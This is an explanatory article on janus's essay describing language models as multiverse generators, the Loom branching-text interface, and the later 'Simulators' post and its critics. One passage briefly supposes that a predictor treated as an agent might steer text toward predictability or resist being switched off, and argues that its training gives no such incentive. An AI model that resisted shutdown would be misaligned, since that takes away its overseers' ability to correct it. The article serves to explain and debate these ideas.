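# Language models as multiverse generators: janus's 2021 essay and its influence

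## The 2021 essay: a prompt as the start of many possible texts

"Language models are multiverse generators" is an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in 2021 on the website generative.ink. It concerns programs such as GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI that continues any text a user gives it. The essay describes the given text as the root of a tree. Each path is one way the text might continue, with its own events and characters, and each run of the program follows one path. As a model for this tree, janus used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The idea later influenced a good deal of thinking about the characters that chatbots play.

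### How GPT-3 produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a text, called the prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The old man opened the", the token "door" might get 0.4, "box" 0.05 and "seventeen" almost zero. A simple program then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back to the model. GPT-3 produces all its text by repeating these steps.

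The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so even a fairly predictable passage is very unlikely to turn up twice. If each of 100 tokens had a probability of one half, that exact passage would appear about once in 10^30 runs.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who tried it that June through OpenAI's test interface, reported in *GPT-3* that the model was 116 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, and that users could steer it by writing prompts, without further training. It was a base model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. Most people now use language models after post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant with a consistent manner. GPT-3 in 2020 had no such manner and would continue a recipe, a court transcript or a lovers' quarrel in whatever voice the text so far suggested. If the text suggested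 several voices, different runs would continue it in different ones.

### The writer and the two texts

The wiki page *Janus* describes a pseudonymous alignment researcher, also known as repligate and moire, who first appeared in 2020 on the chat server of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation selections from the work*, which a former housemate wrote for a bound collection of janus's posts, gives more of the history. Before 2020 janus was an amateur optics researcher who studied interference patterns in light. In the summer of 2020 an old school friend introduced janus to GPT-3. Janus then spent hundreds of hours playing with it, first through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on the model, and later through direct access from OpenAI.

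Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell presented the idea in an academic paper in February 2021. *Multiversal views on language models* proposed treating generative language models as multiverse generators and argued that human imagination works in a similar way. Reynolds and McDonell published a workshop version that April at a conference on intelligent user interfaces. Within days of first posting the paper, they also released a companion paper on how to write prompts, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which used GPT-3 as a case study. janus adapted half of the companion paper into a post on generative.ink, which links the pseudonym to the paper published under their names. Accounts differ on whether janus is one person or a name that Reynolds and McDonell shared.

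### From sampling to a multiverse

*Multiversal views* begins its argument with the sampling loop. Because each draw is random, running the loop twice on one prompt will usually give two different continuations. A user can keep both, run the loop several times from the end of each, and keep those results too, which produces a tree with the prompt at its root. A branch is one path through the tree, and Reynolds and McDonell call the whole tree a multiverse.

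With 50,257 options at every step, a prompt has about 10^47 possible continuations that are ten tokens long. Nearly all of them are gibberish to which the model gives almost no probability, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list. The tree of continuations depends on the sampling as well as the model. Users can turn the randomness down, and at the lowest setting, temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, which leaves only one path.

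The essay then draws an analogy with quantum mechanics, which gives probabilities for the results of a measurement. In the textbook account, the measurement "collapses" the range of possible results into one. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed doing without the collapse. On his view, the quantum state keeps evolving by the same equation during the measurement, the observer becomes part of it, and every result occurs, each in its own branch with an observer who sees only that result. In the analogy, a text stands for the present state of a world, and the model stands for the physical law that evolves that state into many futures of differing weight. *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, a post that brought the essay to the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the analogy as a "playful metaphysical frame", which seems the right way to take it.

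The essay also borrows from David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing and a defender of Everett. His book *The Fabric of Reality* describes a virtual reality generator, a device that takes the current state of an environment and produces the possible transitions to the next state. Each generator can render only some environments, but Deutsch holds that people could one day build a universal one that can render every physically possible environment. Reynolds and McDonell grant that language models fall far short of this, but they regard GPT-3 as a first approximation because a user can describe a scene in ordinary words, even one nobody has written about, and get back many versions of what happens next.

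The argument relies more on Deutsch than on Everett. Deutsch provides the idea of a rule that isn't specific to any one story and can run many of them, depending on its starting state. That idea became the core of janus's 2022 essay "Simulators".

### Two kinds of multiplicity

A physical state in Deutsch's scheme specifies everything about the present and leaves only the future open. A text always leaves parts of the present open too. A paragraph about a man in a kitchen leaves out what is in the drawer, what year it is and whether he is lying, and any of these may matter on the next page.

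Reynolds and McDonell therefore separate two sources of branching. Dynamic multiplicity is the many futures that can follow from the same underlying situation. If the man is lying, for example, he may or may not get caught. Interpretational multiplicity is the many situations that fit the same text, since the man could be lying or telling the truth. The tree below a prompt contains both, so some branches conflict over what happens next and others over what was already true when the prompt ended.

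Anyone who writes prompts quickly runs into interpretational multiplicity. If a prompt consists of "Translate French to English" and a French sentence, GPT-3 may continue with a second French sentence, because the text could equally be the start of a longer French passage to be translated. Adding the label "English:" at the end rules that situation out. In the companion paper, Reynolds and McDonell suggest that the worked examples users often put in a prompt mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned, and teach it little that is new. On this account, the examples reduce the number of situations that fit the text.

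The same pair of ideas applies to people. A reader halfway through a novel holds several versions of its world in mind and drops some of them as they read on, while a writer tries out several continuations before settling on one. For example, a reader may not know whether a mentor will turn out to be good or evil, and a skilled author may deliberately keep both readings plausible for a long time. Most readers will recognise this observation, but it isn't based on measurements of readers.

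### The mentor, in numbers

The case of the mentor is small enough to calculate. Suppose that a story so far leaves a probability of 0.7 that he is good and 0.3 that he is evil. The next event is that he either locks the door behind his pupil or leaves it unlocked. A good mentor locks it with probability 0.1, an evil one with probability 0.6. (All these figures are invented.)

The overall probability of "locked the door" is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25. The evil mentor contributes 0.18 of that, so once the program has sampled "locked the door", the probability that he is evil is 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. On the branch where he leaves the door unlocked, the good mentor contributes 0.63 and the evil one 0.12, so the probability that he is evil drops to 0.12 / 0.75 = 0.16.

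In general, for a next event x and hidden situations s that fit the prompt:

P(x | prompt) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × P(x | s, prompt)

The sum runs over every hidden situation s, each weighted by its probability given the prompt, P(s | prompt). Interpretational multiplicity is the spread of these weights. Dynamic multiplicity is the spread in P(x | s, prompt) once s is fixed. For example, a mentor who is certainly evil still leaves the door unlocked four times in ten. After x has happened, Bayes' rule gives each situation a new weight, equal to its old weight times P(x | s, prompt) divided by P(x | prompt).

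One random draw can change the probabilities of everything that follows it. Suppose the story later gives the mentor a second chance to do something sinister, again with probability 0.1 if he is good and 0.6 if he is evil. At the outset, the probability of such an act was 0.25. On the branch with the locked door, it is 0.28 × 0.1 + 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.46. If the act happens, two draws have raised the probability that he is evil from 0.3 to 0.94. The average across the whole tree is still 0.3, because the locked-door side has a quarter of the weight at 0.72 and the other side has three quarters at 0.16.

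A human author usually knows that the mentor is evil and has him lock the door for that reason. The sampling loop oddly reverses this order: the locked door is chosen first, at random, and the mentor's villainy follows as the best explanation for it. The finished stories come out in the same proportions either way, because 0.3 × 0.6 and 0.25 × 0.72 are both 0.18. No reader could tell from the text alone which procedure had produced it, provided that the model's probabilities matched those of human authors, which GPT-3's did only roughly.

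*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the point with the game of twenty questions, in which a human tries to guess an object the chatbot has supposedly thought of. The chatbot never commits to an object. Several objects are consistent with the answers so far, and every new answer shrinks that set. In the formula, the objects are the hidden situations, and an answer sets the weight of some of them to zero. The paper then treats the chatbot's own character in the same way, as a set of possible roles that the conversation gradually narrows, and a figure there is captioned "Large language models are multiverse generators".

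The model need not contain a list of weighted situations, because the formula describes only the output probabilities, which many different mechanisms could produce. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* takes no position on whether the possible roles are explicitly represented inside the system. An earlier version of the housemate's preface, *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation selections from the work*, goes further and says that models "simulate a weighted superposition of many possible generative processes". This restates the formula if it describes the output, but a claim about the mechanism would need evidence from inside the model.

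### Where the physics stops

People who use this picture often say that sampling collapses the tree into one branch, but collapse belongs to the textbook account that Everett set out to replace. In Everett's account, all the branches continue and an observer finds herself on one of them. Applied to text, this would make the whole tree the reality and a single printout one inhabitant's view of it. In a later post, *Language Ex Machina*, janus also compares sampling with measurement, with each draw adding some bits of specification to a branch. That comparison does not depend on collapse, because it is ordinary information theory. An event of probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits, so the locked door, at 0.25, adds exactly 2 bits, and the unlocked door about 0.4.

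A deeper difference is that text has no counterpart to quantum interference, which janus had studied in light. In quantum mechanics each route to an outcome has an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex. Physicists add the amplitudes of all the routes, then square the magnitude of the sum to get a probability. If two routes have amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2, either one alone would give the outcome a probability of 1/4, but with both open the amplitudes cancel and the probability is zero. In text, the good mentor contributes 0.07 to the probability of the locked door, the evil one contributes 0.18, and the two contributions can only add. A physicist would call the preface's "superposition" a mixture, meaning ordinary uncertainty about which of several things is true.

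The unsampled branches also have a different standing. Everett's other branches are as real as this one. A language model, to extend a text, computes the probabilities of the next token for that text alone. It does not work out what would have followed the tokens that lost the draw. Those continuations exist only in the sense that somebody could go back and generate them, and each one costs another run of the model. (Loom, the interface that janus built for exploring the tree, makes such runs convenient.)

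Without interference and the reality of the other branches, the physics reduces to a state, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next state, and a tree of outcomes, all of which probability theory had before Everett. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the choice of analogy to the habits of AI specialists, who know physics better than the study of narrative, and notes that literary theory has long used its own term, "possible worlds", for what fiction describes. This criticism is fair about interpretational multiplicity, because critics had studied stories that support several incompatible worlds long before GPT-3. The physical analogy adds the probabilities and the step-by-step rule, and a user needs both to decide whether to generate five continuations or five hundred.

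### Chess engines and poker solvers

A more damaging objection came from a LessWrong reader who had found the essay natural to think with and had got ideas from it, and who distrusted it partly for that reason. The reader's objection was that many other processes branch too. The chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero assign a value to each available move, as does PioSolver, a program that computes poker strategies. A standard formula, the softmax, can turn these values into probabilities by raising e to the power of each value and dividing each result by the total. Sampling a move and repeating the process gives a tree with weighted branches. By this reasoning, one could write "Stockfish is a multiverse generator" and change little else in the essay. It would only seem less beautiful, because people don't read meaning into chess moves as they do into text.

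The objection succeeds against the tree alone, since every random process that runs in steps has branches and weights. Small differences in shape, such as the fact that different lines of play in chess can reach the same position while two texts that have diverged never become the same text again, don't seem to matter much.

The best answer came later, in an online discussion of "Simulators". If AlphaZero is given the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, it will play the move it evaluates as strongest rather than imitate Carlsen, and it would do the same with anyone's game. AlphaZero learned by playing to win, which removes differences of style wherever they make winning less likely. GPT-3 learned to match human text, so it had to learn how writers differ. It is therefore more likely to write a clumsy second paragraph if the first is by a clumsy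 author.

In terms of the formula, a chess position leaves almost nothing hidden. The board shows both players the whole situation, and a program built only to win has no use for knowing who moved the pieces there. Chess engines therefore have dynamic multiplicity but hardly any interpretational multiplicity. However, a network trained on records of human games to predict the next move could well continue in something like Carlsen's style, or a beginner's, depending on the moves it received. Interpretational multiplicity depends on training to predict a varied population of human players or writers, not on whether the data consists of words or chess moves.

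Poker does not fit this division neatly, because a player cannot see the opponent's cards. A solver assigns a probability to each hand the opponent might hold and revises it after every bet. The calculation is the same as in the mentor example. If a strong hand replaces the evil heart and a large bet replaces the locked door, the same figures apply, and the bet raises the probability of a strong hand from 0.3 to 0.72. So interpretational multiplicity is not unique to language models either, and a defence of the essay that rests entirely on hidden situations also applies to PioSolver.

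A poker solver and GPT-3 still differ in the range of things that can be hidden. In two-player Texas hold 'em, the opponent holds one of 1,326 possible two-card hands, and the deal has already settled which one. The solver also assumes it knows how the opponent plays each hand, and wild bets don't change that assumption. In a story, the mentor's character has not been settled in advance, and there is no fixed list of possibilities. His motives, the genre, whether the passage is a parody, and what sort of person is writing it are all open. GPT-3's probabilities depend on all of these at once, because they all affect which word comes next in human text. The essay's title refers to branching, which dice games also have. The essay's stronger claim is that a prompt leaves open who is speaking and in what kind of world, and that each sampled word helps to settle this.

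## Loom: an interface for exploring the branches

Loom is a program that saves many continuations of a text as a tree, and the user can move between branches, choose among them and edit them. Janus built it for GPT-3. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Loom's public code repository was created on 12 February 2021, the day Reynolds and McDonell first posted their paper on multiverses.

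### From a retry button to a tree

AI Dungeon, the game through which janus first used GPT-3, showed one continuation at a time. A player who disliked it could press "retry" and wait about 15 seconds for another. According to janus's account in *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023), the first continuation was usually far worse than what a few more tries would produce, and janus often wanted to follow several continuations. The game could not store branches, so janus saved them in linked Google documents and later copied them into a tree in a drawing app. After that, janus used a home-made web app that ran many AI Dungeon games in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations of one prompt together.

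The name came from one of these stories, in which a character spoke of a "Loom of Time" for weaving possible futures into one history. Janus had another character ask about it, and one branch produced an operating manual for the device. Janus built the interface after OpenAI gave janus direct access to GPT-3.

In Reynolds and McDonell's drier version, people who used GPT-3 as a linear writing assistant wanted more of its ideas at once, and a tree seemed the best way to organise them. In *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, the housemate who introduced janus's collected posts credits the multiverse idea with helping to inspire Loom. Janus's own account suggests that the influence also ran the other way, since the wish to keep several branches came from pressing retry. The essay probably contributed to the design mainly by treating the whole tree as worth writing, with a single finished story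 as only one possible product.

### A session, step by step

Suppose a user types the opening of a story in which a mentor leads his pupil into a cellar. This opening becomes the root of the tree. The user asks for four children, and Loom requests four continuations from GPT-3 and attaches each to the root as a node. In one the mentor locks the door, in two he lights a lamp, and the last turns into an advertisement for wine. The story is invented, but socketteer's *loom*, the page that hosts the program's code, lists all the commands.

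The user opens the child with the locked door, rewrites its clumsy final sentence, and saves the edit as a new sibling, which leaves the original intact. The model then generates four more continuations from the edited version. If none of them is good, the user can press the left arrow to return to the parent, the down arrow to move to the next sibling, or a single key to jump to the root. The lamp-lit branches are still there, and the user can continue one of them later.

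Loom has two main views of the tree. The "visualize" view draws the nodes and the links between them. The user can collapse parts of the drawing or "hoist" any node, which temporarily makes it act as the root. The "read" view shows one node and all its ancestors as continuous text, so the page looks like an ordinary story. Large trees soon become hard to navigate, so Reynolds and McDonell added chapters, bookmarks, tags and a search that can be limited to one subtree.

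A later display, the "block multiverse", shows probabilities instead of finished continuations. The user presses "Wavefunction" and then "Propagate", and Loom plots the possible next tokens as blocks, followed by the tokens that could come after each. If "door" has a probability of 0.4 and "slowly" follows it with a probability of 0.25, the path "door slowly" has a probability of 0.1. When the user clicks on "door", Loom rescales the plot so that "door" counts as the whole, and "slowly" rises to 0.25. The user can also enter a known continuation, such as the sentence a human author actually wrote, and Loom colours its path black.

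The plot shows options that sampling tends to miss. A token with a probability of 0.02 will be missing from four samples about 92% of the time, but the plot can still show it as its own thin block.

### Where to branch

A program that builds a tree automatically needs a rule for where to split it. Splitting at fixed token intervals works badly because at many points only one token makes sense. After "once upon a", GPT-3 would give nearly all the probability to "time", and a branch that starts with anything else is likely to be nonsense.

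Reynolds and McDonell therefore proposed adaptive branching, in which the program takes distinct tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and each token starts a branch. With a threshold of 0.9, a token with probability 0.99 is enough by itself, so there is one branch. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, taking the most likely tokens first gives three branches, while drawing them at random may give four. In a stretch of ten tokens where seven are nearly certain and the other three have three branches each, the tree has 27 paths, compared with 59,049 if all ten had three branches.

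The method measures uncertainty about the next token, which isn't always uncertainty about the story. If GPT-3 gives "big" and "large" similar probabilities, the tree splits even though the choice doesn't affect the plot.

### How much a choice contributes

A user who only picks branches still shapes the text. Choosing one of eight equally likely branches adds three bits of information, since log₂ 8 = 3. Randomly sampling the tokens adds far more. For example, 100 tokens that each had a probability of one half add 100 bits.

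Three bits of selection can still have a large effect, because the user decides what to select for. Suppose one continuation in eight hints that the mentor is lying, and the user picks such a continuation ten times in a row. If the rounds were independent, an unguided run would contain all ten hints about once in a billion tries (8¹⁰). The rounds aren't independent, which usually helps the user. For example, selecting the locked door takes two bits, but selecting a second sinister act then takes only 1.1, because the mentor is now probably evil.

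However, a user can only select a feature that appears in at least one sample. If one continuation in eight has the feature, eight samples have about a 66% chance of including it. If only one in a thousand has it, even a hundred samples have less than a 10% chance, and typing a few words is much quicker. The appendix to *Cyborgism* describes how janus combined selection with typing. Janus typically generated fewer than five continuations at a branch point but sometimes a hundred or more, usually branched again within a paragraph, and occasionally typed half a sentence or a single word.

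A choice among eight branches supplies at most three bits of information. If seven of the branches are gibberish, any user would pick the eighth, so the choice adds almost nothing personal to the text.

### The first users

Reynolds and McDonell tested their prototypes on five people, who produced the equivalent of thousands of pages of stories with GPT-3. Three of the five reported a creative freedom they had not imagined. Reynolds and McDonell conclude that the early results "leave no doubt" about the power of language models as writing assistants, a much stronger claim than five users can support. The test had no comparison group, such as people using GPT-3 in an ordinary text window, and a page count is weak evidence when the model writes most of the pages.

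Reynolds and McDonell found that users became passive when a prototype made it easy to generate text but hard to edit or rearrange it. Users accepted the model's wording and the shape of the tree as given, much as if they were playing a text adventure. This was fun and an efficient way to explore alternatives, but it was not the two-way collaboration that Reynolds and McDonell wanted. They also found that design flaws could easily damage users' sense of owning the work. They set out to make editing easier. They also added floating notes, which belong to no particular branch, after noticing that users kept a separate file open for passages they liked.

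### Writing by selection

The essay "Language Ex Machina" is an extreme case of writing by selection. Its prompt was little more than its first heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code". The OpenAI base model code-davinci-002 wrote nearly all the words, while janus chose among the branches in Loom and made occasional small edits. Janus later said that most of the ideas were janus's own, or too close to them to be a coincidence, although janus had never told the model about them.

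Readers on LessWrong disagreed sharply about the essay. Some found it profound. One called it fog and objected to its dead links and an invented quotation attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman. Both reactions make sense. Janus was selecting for certain concepts, which came through, but not for real references, so the model's inventions stayed in.

*Cyborgism* turned this way of working into a proposal for alignment research. Many researchers hoped to train models as autonomous research assistants. Kees and Janus objected that this would speed up the development of dangerous agents, and that the training narrows what a model can produce. They wanted to leave base models as they were and have a human supply all the goals. Loom was their standard example of a suitable tool, since its users learn how the model behaves as they prune incoherent branches. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction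 to cyborgism, reports that participants in two training programmes for alignment researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, took up the approach in 2023.

Kees and janus acknowledged that much of their evidence was anecdotal. They also saw that records of human choices would tempt people to automate the choosing, which would bring back the agents they hoped to avoid. Janus's largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300, yet janus wrote that GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment research. The main benefit was a better understanding of language models. That is a good reason for a researcher to spend time in Loom, but it does not show that the method speeds up research.

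### Copies and merged branches

Other programmers soon rebuilt the tool. tel-0s describes *loom(sidian)* as a reimplementation of Loom for the note-taking program Obsidian. When the user presses Ctrl+Space anywhere in a text, the plugin generates several continuations from that point and adds them to a tree in the sidebar.

In *Branching Text Generation in Obsidian*, a developer describes another Obsidian plugin, which puts the text on cards joined by arrows. It builds a prompt by following the arrows backwards from the selected card, so the user can change the prompt by rearranging the cards. The developer took the idea from worldspider, an extension for the code editor VS Code, and calls it "the loom pattern", so by then the name evidently covered a type of interface.

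The branches in all these trees multiply but never rejoin, which is a practical problem. A story with two options at each of ten points has 1,024 endings. The 2021 prototype let a node have several parents, so a writer could bring separate branches to the same outcome or make a loop, which suits stories about time travel. The writer had to make these joins by hand because sampling never produces them. The "NN sampling" directory on Gwern Branwen's website lists a 2024 paper by Summers-Stay and Voss on generating converging narratives for games. Its aim resembles Loom's, but the similarity is not evidence that they share an origin.

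### Branches made of decisions

In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a tree whose branches differ in their assumptions. They took the term "multiverse" from statistics, where a multiverse analysis repeats a calculation under many defensible choices, such as which outliers to exclude, and reports how the result changes. They cite Loom only as one of many related tools, describing it as an earlier interface that called its tree of samples a "multiverse".

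A user of their system might ask, "Should we fear death?" The system first presents ways to approach the question, such as considering what death takes from a person or what it is like to live knowing that one will die. Each option leads to further questions and eventually to an answer. The user can read the assumption that separates two branches and go back to change it, whereas in Loom the user has to work out from the text why the branches differ.

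The system can also treat the meaning of a request as a decision. If a landlord asks how to push out a tenant who has no formal lease, the system first presents a menu of interpretations, in which the landlord wants the lawful procedure, is planning an illegal eviction or is just venting. The menu shows the request's interpretational multiplicity.

Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes, checks and repairs the tree. One check looks for missing options and another for overlapping ones. On average, a philosophy tree has 60 decisions and 140 answers, and a poetry tree has 464 decisions and 632 answers. Ye and colleagues adjusted the checks with one expert in each field until the checks agreed with the expert on 91% of held-out test cases. But the same model proposes the options and searches for gaps, so an option it tends to overlook could easily be missed in both steps.

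Fifteen people tried the system for philosophy, poetry and writing rules for AI assistants. The philosophy participants developed an essay with ChatGPT and revised it after using the tree. The rule writers compared four sample answers to a controversial or risky request, wrote a rule, and rewrote it after working through a tree. Participants said the system helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore alternatives. Unlike the 2021 test, this one included a baseline to compare the tree with. But the baseline always came first, and most essays improve with revision. If half the participants had started with the tree, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of a second attempt.

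## From multiverse generators to simulators and simulated characters, 2022–2023

Janus's sessions with GPT-3, some of them hundreds of pages long, were full of characters who made plans, argued with each other and vanished when the scene changed. In September 2022 janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Simulators*, a long post about what sort of system produces such characters. It shifts the focus from the tree of possible texts, the main subject of the 2021 essay, to the rule that generates the tree and the things that appear in it.

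### The rule and the characters

Janus calls a model a simulator when it has learned to predict data and someone then uses it to generate more data, step by step. A simulacrum is anything that appears in the result, such as a character, a quarrel or a storm. Janus compares the simulator to the fixed rule that switches cells on and off in Conway's Game of Life, and simulacra to gliders, which are patterns that travel across the game's grid. The rule itself doesn't travel, and it applies equally to grids without gliders.

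This distinction affects how to read a test result. Janus thought that researchers who concluded from a wrong answer that GPT-3 didn't know something were making a mistake similar to blaming the laws of physics for a student's failed exam. A different prompt might have produced a character that answered better. *Simulators* cites cases in which writing a prompt as Python code raised accuracy at sorting lists by 400%, and reordering the worked examples in a prompt raised benchmark scores by up to 30%. So a score from one prompt is only a lower bound on what the model can do. These cases don't show that the knowledge belongs to a character, because a change of format could help the network for reasons unrelated to who seems to be speaking.

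In a comment under the post, janus added a thought experiment about a machine that takes a picture and opens a window onto a parallel world that matches it. If the people behind the window do something stupid, the obvious response is to try another picture or rerun the same one, since a picture leaves much of the world open and each run may reveal a different one. Nobody would call the machine stupid, and janus suggested that people call GPT-3 stupid because they think of it as a mind.

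### What changed after 2021

Janus kept the 2021 essay's sampling loop and its comparison of the model to a physical law that moves a state forward. The many-worlds interpretation became less prominent, because janus now used physics mainly to distinguish a law from the things that obey it.

*Simulators* also covers the idea that a prompt leaves much undetermined, but more briefly than the 2021 essay. It notes that most training texts don't determine what process actually wrote them, and leaves the consequences for later. One reader proposed the names "speculator" and "speculation", partly because "simulator" suggests faithful reproduction of a known system. Janus agreed that "simulator" was misleading in this way, and said that the post had not emphasised how much a prompt leaves undetermined, although janus had written a lot about it in drafts. Janus still preferred "simulator" because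 "speculator" sounds like an agent with opinions. Critics later objected to the post on grounds that the 2021 essay had already covered and the post had mostly left out.

The account of training was new. For each token during training, GPT-3 received a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it had given to the token that actually came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model minimises its expected penalty by giving the true probabilities, not by favouring happier or more dramatic endings. Suppose the mentor in the earlier example locks the door in a quarter of all stories that begin the same way. A model that gives "locked" a probability of 0.25 has an average penalty of 0.56 (using natural logarithms), while one that gives it 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69.

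Alignment theorists called AI systems that answer questions "oracles", and people often tested GPT-3 as if it were one. Janus replied that GPT-3's training rewarded realism, which includes predicting people's mistakes, and did not favour true statements. "Borges and AI", a 2023 essay by Léon Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf, similarly compares a language model to the garden of forking paths in Jorge Luis Borges's story, where a reader can wander among all plausible texts with nothing to mark which ones are true.

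### Predicting agents

Before GPT-3, most alignment theory concerned agents, meaning systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. In an agent, the trained system itself has the goal. Janus argued that in GPT-3, the goals belong to the characters the trained network writes, and two characters in the same scene can have opposite aims. For example, the network will continue a story about a smuggler by planning his route and bribes, then have the border police catch him if the plot goes that way.

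The general claim, which Janus called the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of competence, up to a ceiling set by the model's own power. It follows from the older orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, and from the premise that agents can in principle be predicted. A better predictor therefore doesn't necessarily produce better agents.

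GPT-3 could still be seen as an agent whose goal is to predict text or to play roles well, and Gwern Branwen had said something like this. Janus objected that such an agent should want text that is easier to predict, and might steer a story towards repetition or resist being switched off. GPT-3's training gives it no reason to do so, because in training the model predicts texts that people have already written, and its predictions never change what it has to predict next.

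A different kind of training shows how the incentive could arise. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Janus mentions one such network that drew anime characters with their hands always out of sight. Hands are hard to draw, and the network could avoid them because its training judged only the images it produced. GPT-3 could not avoid difficult words in the same way, because its training penalized it for poorly predicting the next word in existing text.

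This argument is about incentives and can't establish what goals a trained network has. Janus conceded this in the comments and added that training does not strictly constrain the computation a model learns. The argument also applies only to pure prediction and not to assistants, because chat training often scores text that the model itself generated.

It is harder to determine how capable simulated agents can be. Janus claimed that a predictor could outperform everyone in its training data, and gave the Decision Transformer as the best example. This model learns from recorded play and is then asked for a high score. According to the post, it matched the best methods even when it had learned from random play. A commenter who had run the experiment reported that on several simulated movement tasks, a model trained on random data achieved only 4% of the performance of one with access to expert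 data. Janus promised a correction. The example doesn't support the general claim, though the claim may still be right.

### Does a language model simulate anything?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later reviewed *Simulators* and called its core thesis wrong. By his definition, a simulator predicts a system by working out how it changes from one moment to the next and stepping it forward. He doubted that GPT-4 predicts text this way, and took his main counterexample from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote it could easily multiply the primes, but a model predicting the text from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it.

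The example also complicates the 2021 essay. Only one pair of primes fits the product, but a model that can't factor the number will spread its probability over many answers. A wide tree can therefore mean either that the prompt is ambiguous or that the model can't work out the answer, and the tree looks the same to a Loom user in both cases.

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner replied to Habryka that the text is the whole state of the simulated world, and GPT supplies the rule for getting from one state to the next. He rejected the reading in which GPT contains a model of the physical Earth and runs it forward to find out what someone will type. Some readers adopted something closer to that reading. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) assumes that simulators "internally represent possible configurations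 of real-world systems" and builds a mathematical model on that assumption.

A chess game shows what it means for text to be the state. A reader gave GPT-3 the opening moves 1.e4 c5 2.d4 cxd4, and GPT-3 continued with a plausible game until move 13, when it moved Black's queen to c8, a square still occupied by Black's own bishop. A chess program would never do this, because its state is the board. GPT-3 had only a line of notation, in which "Qc8" looks like any other move. The twelve legal moves by each side before that suggest that the network was tracking the pieces to some extent, so it may represent more internally than the text. But nothing outside the text forced it to track them correctly.

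Jan K, who wrote up a seminar series on the theory in early 2023, formalized the textual reading. In this version, T is the set of tokens, a trajectory x is a finite sequence of tokens, and the transition rule φ maps each trajectory to a probability distribution over T. The sampling loop becomes an evolution operator, which draws a token t from φ(x) and appends it to x to give xt. The simulator is the rule φ, and a simulacrum exists through a particular trajectory.

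These definitions are clear, but they fit almost any program that generates a sequence. Habryka made this complaint next, and asked what anyone could predict with them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, offered a rule of thumb for base models: work out what real process most likely produced the text so far, then ask what that process would write next. This fails for hard arithmetic, but Shah thought it a good first approximation. It suggests that a base model will struggle to write a carefully reasoned rap about the benefits of blood donation, because few people both reason that way and write raps. Shah found that such combinations were hard to get, and that the usual remedy was a prompt that made an unusual author plausible. Habryka replied that the rule mostly restates what the model was trained to do. That seems true, but the restatement was useful to the many people who were predicting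 GPT-3's behaviour from theories about goal-seeking agents.

Zack M. Davis defended the post on similar grounds. He agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't advance a simulated world step by step, and suggested that janus might have chosen a better word. But he thought the important point was that training on prediction had copied intelligence out of human text, which the AI categories of 2014 had not allowed for. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, agreed that earlier theorists had missed something big but thought the new vocabulary didn't explain anything, since saying that GPT-4 wrote a sentence because it was simulating someone who would write it doesn't explain how it did so.

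Janus later said that *Simulators* "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" and that people who found it controversial had mostly misread it. Janus still endorsed the content and thought the words had helped people who had trouble expressing what they had noticed. This judgment is fair on the textual reading but less fair to Habryka, because the post calls GPT a compression of the universe into a generative rule, which a reader could reasonably take as a claim about what goes on inside the model.

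### Many authors, and text that drifts

Ryan Greenblatt's *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (2023) made two more precise objections. The first is that the word "simulation" suggests a single world, while a language model has to allow for many. Greenblatt gave the model code-davinci-002 the opening of a New York news story in which John McCain, the late senator, has been seen bartending at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, he estimated that the model assigned about a 90% probability to the text coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Even if it did, the opening would not reveal which Onion writer wrote it or when. The model's next-token probabilities therefore combine predictions for many possible authors. This is the same idea as interpretational multiplicity, and Greenblatt acknowledged that janus understood it. He wanted to drop the term "simulation" because readers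 kept missing this point.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had also chosen "predictor" over "simulator" in his own work, said the disagreement was about terminology. Lawrence Chan replied that "prediction" has its own drawback, because it blurs the difference between the model and the characters it predicts, which leads people to ask whether GPT is an agent that wants to predict well.

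Greenblatt's second objection applies to the multiverse as well as the simulator. A model can predict human text well and still generate bad text. Suppose someone adds a new token that never occurs in human writing and changes the model so that it always gives this token a probability of 1%. On human text, this increases the loss by −ln 0.99, or only about 0.01 per token. (Greenblatt's post prints 0.101, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) But when the model generates 1,000 tokens, the chance that the new token appears at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. After that, the model could do anything, because training never tested it on texts that contain the token.

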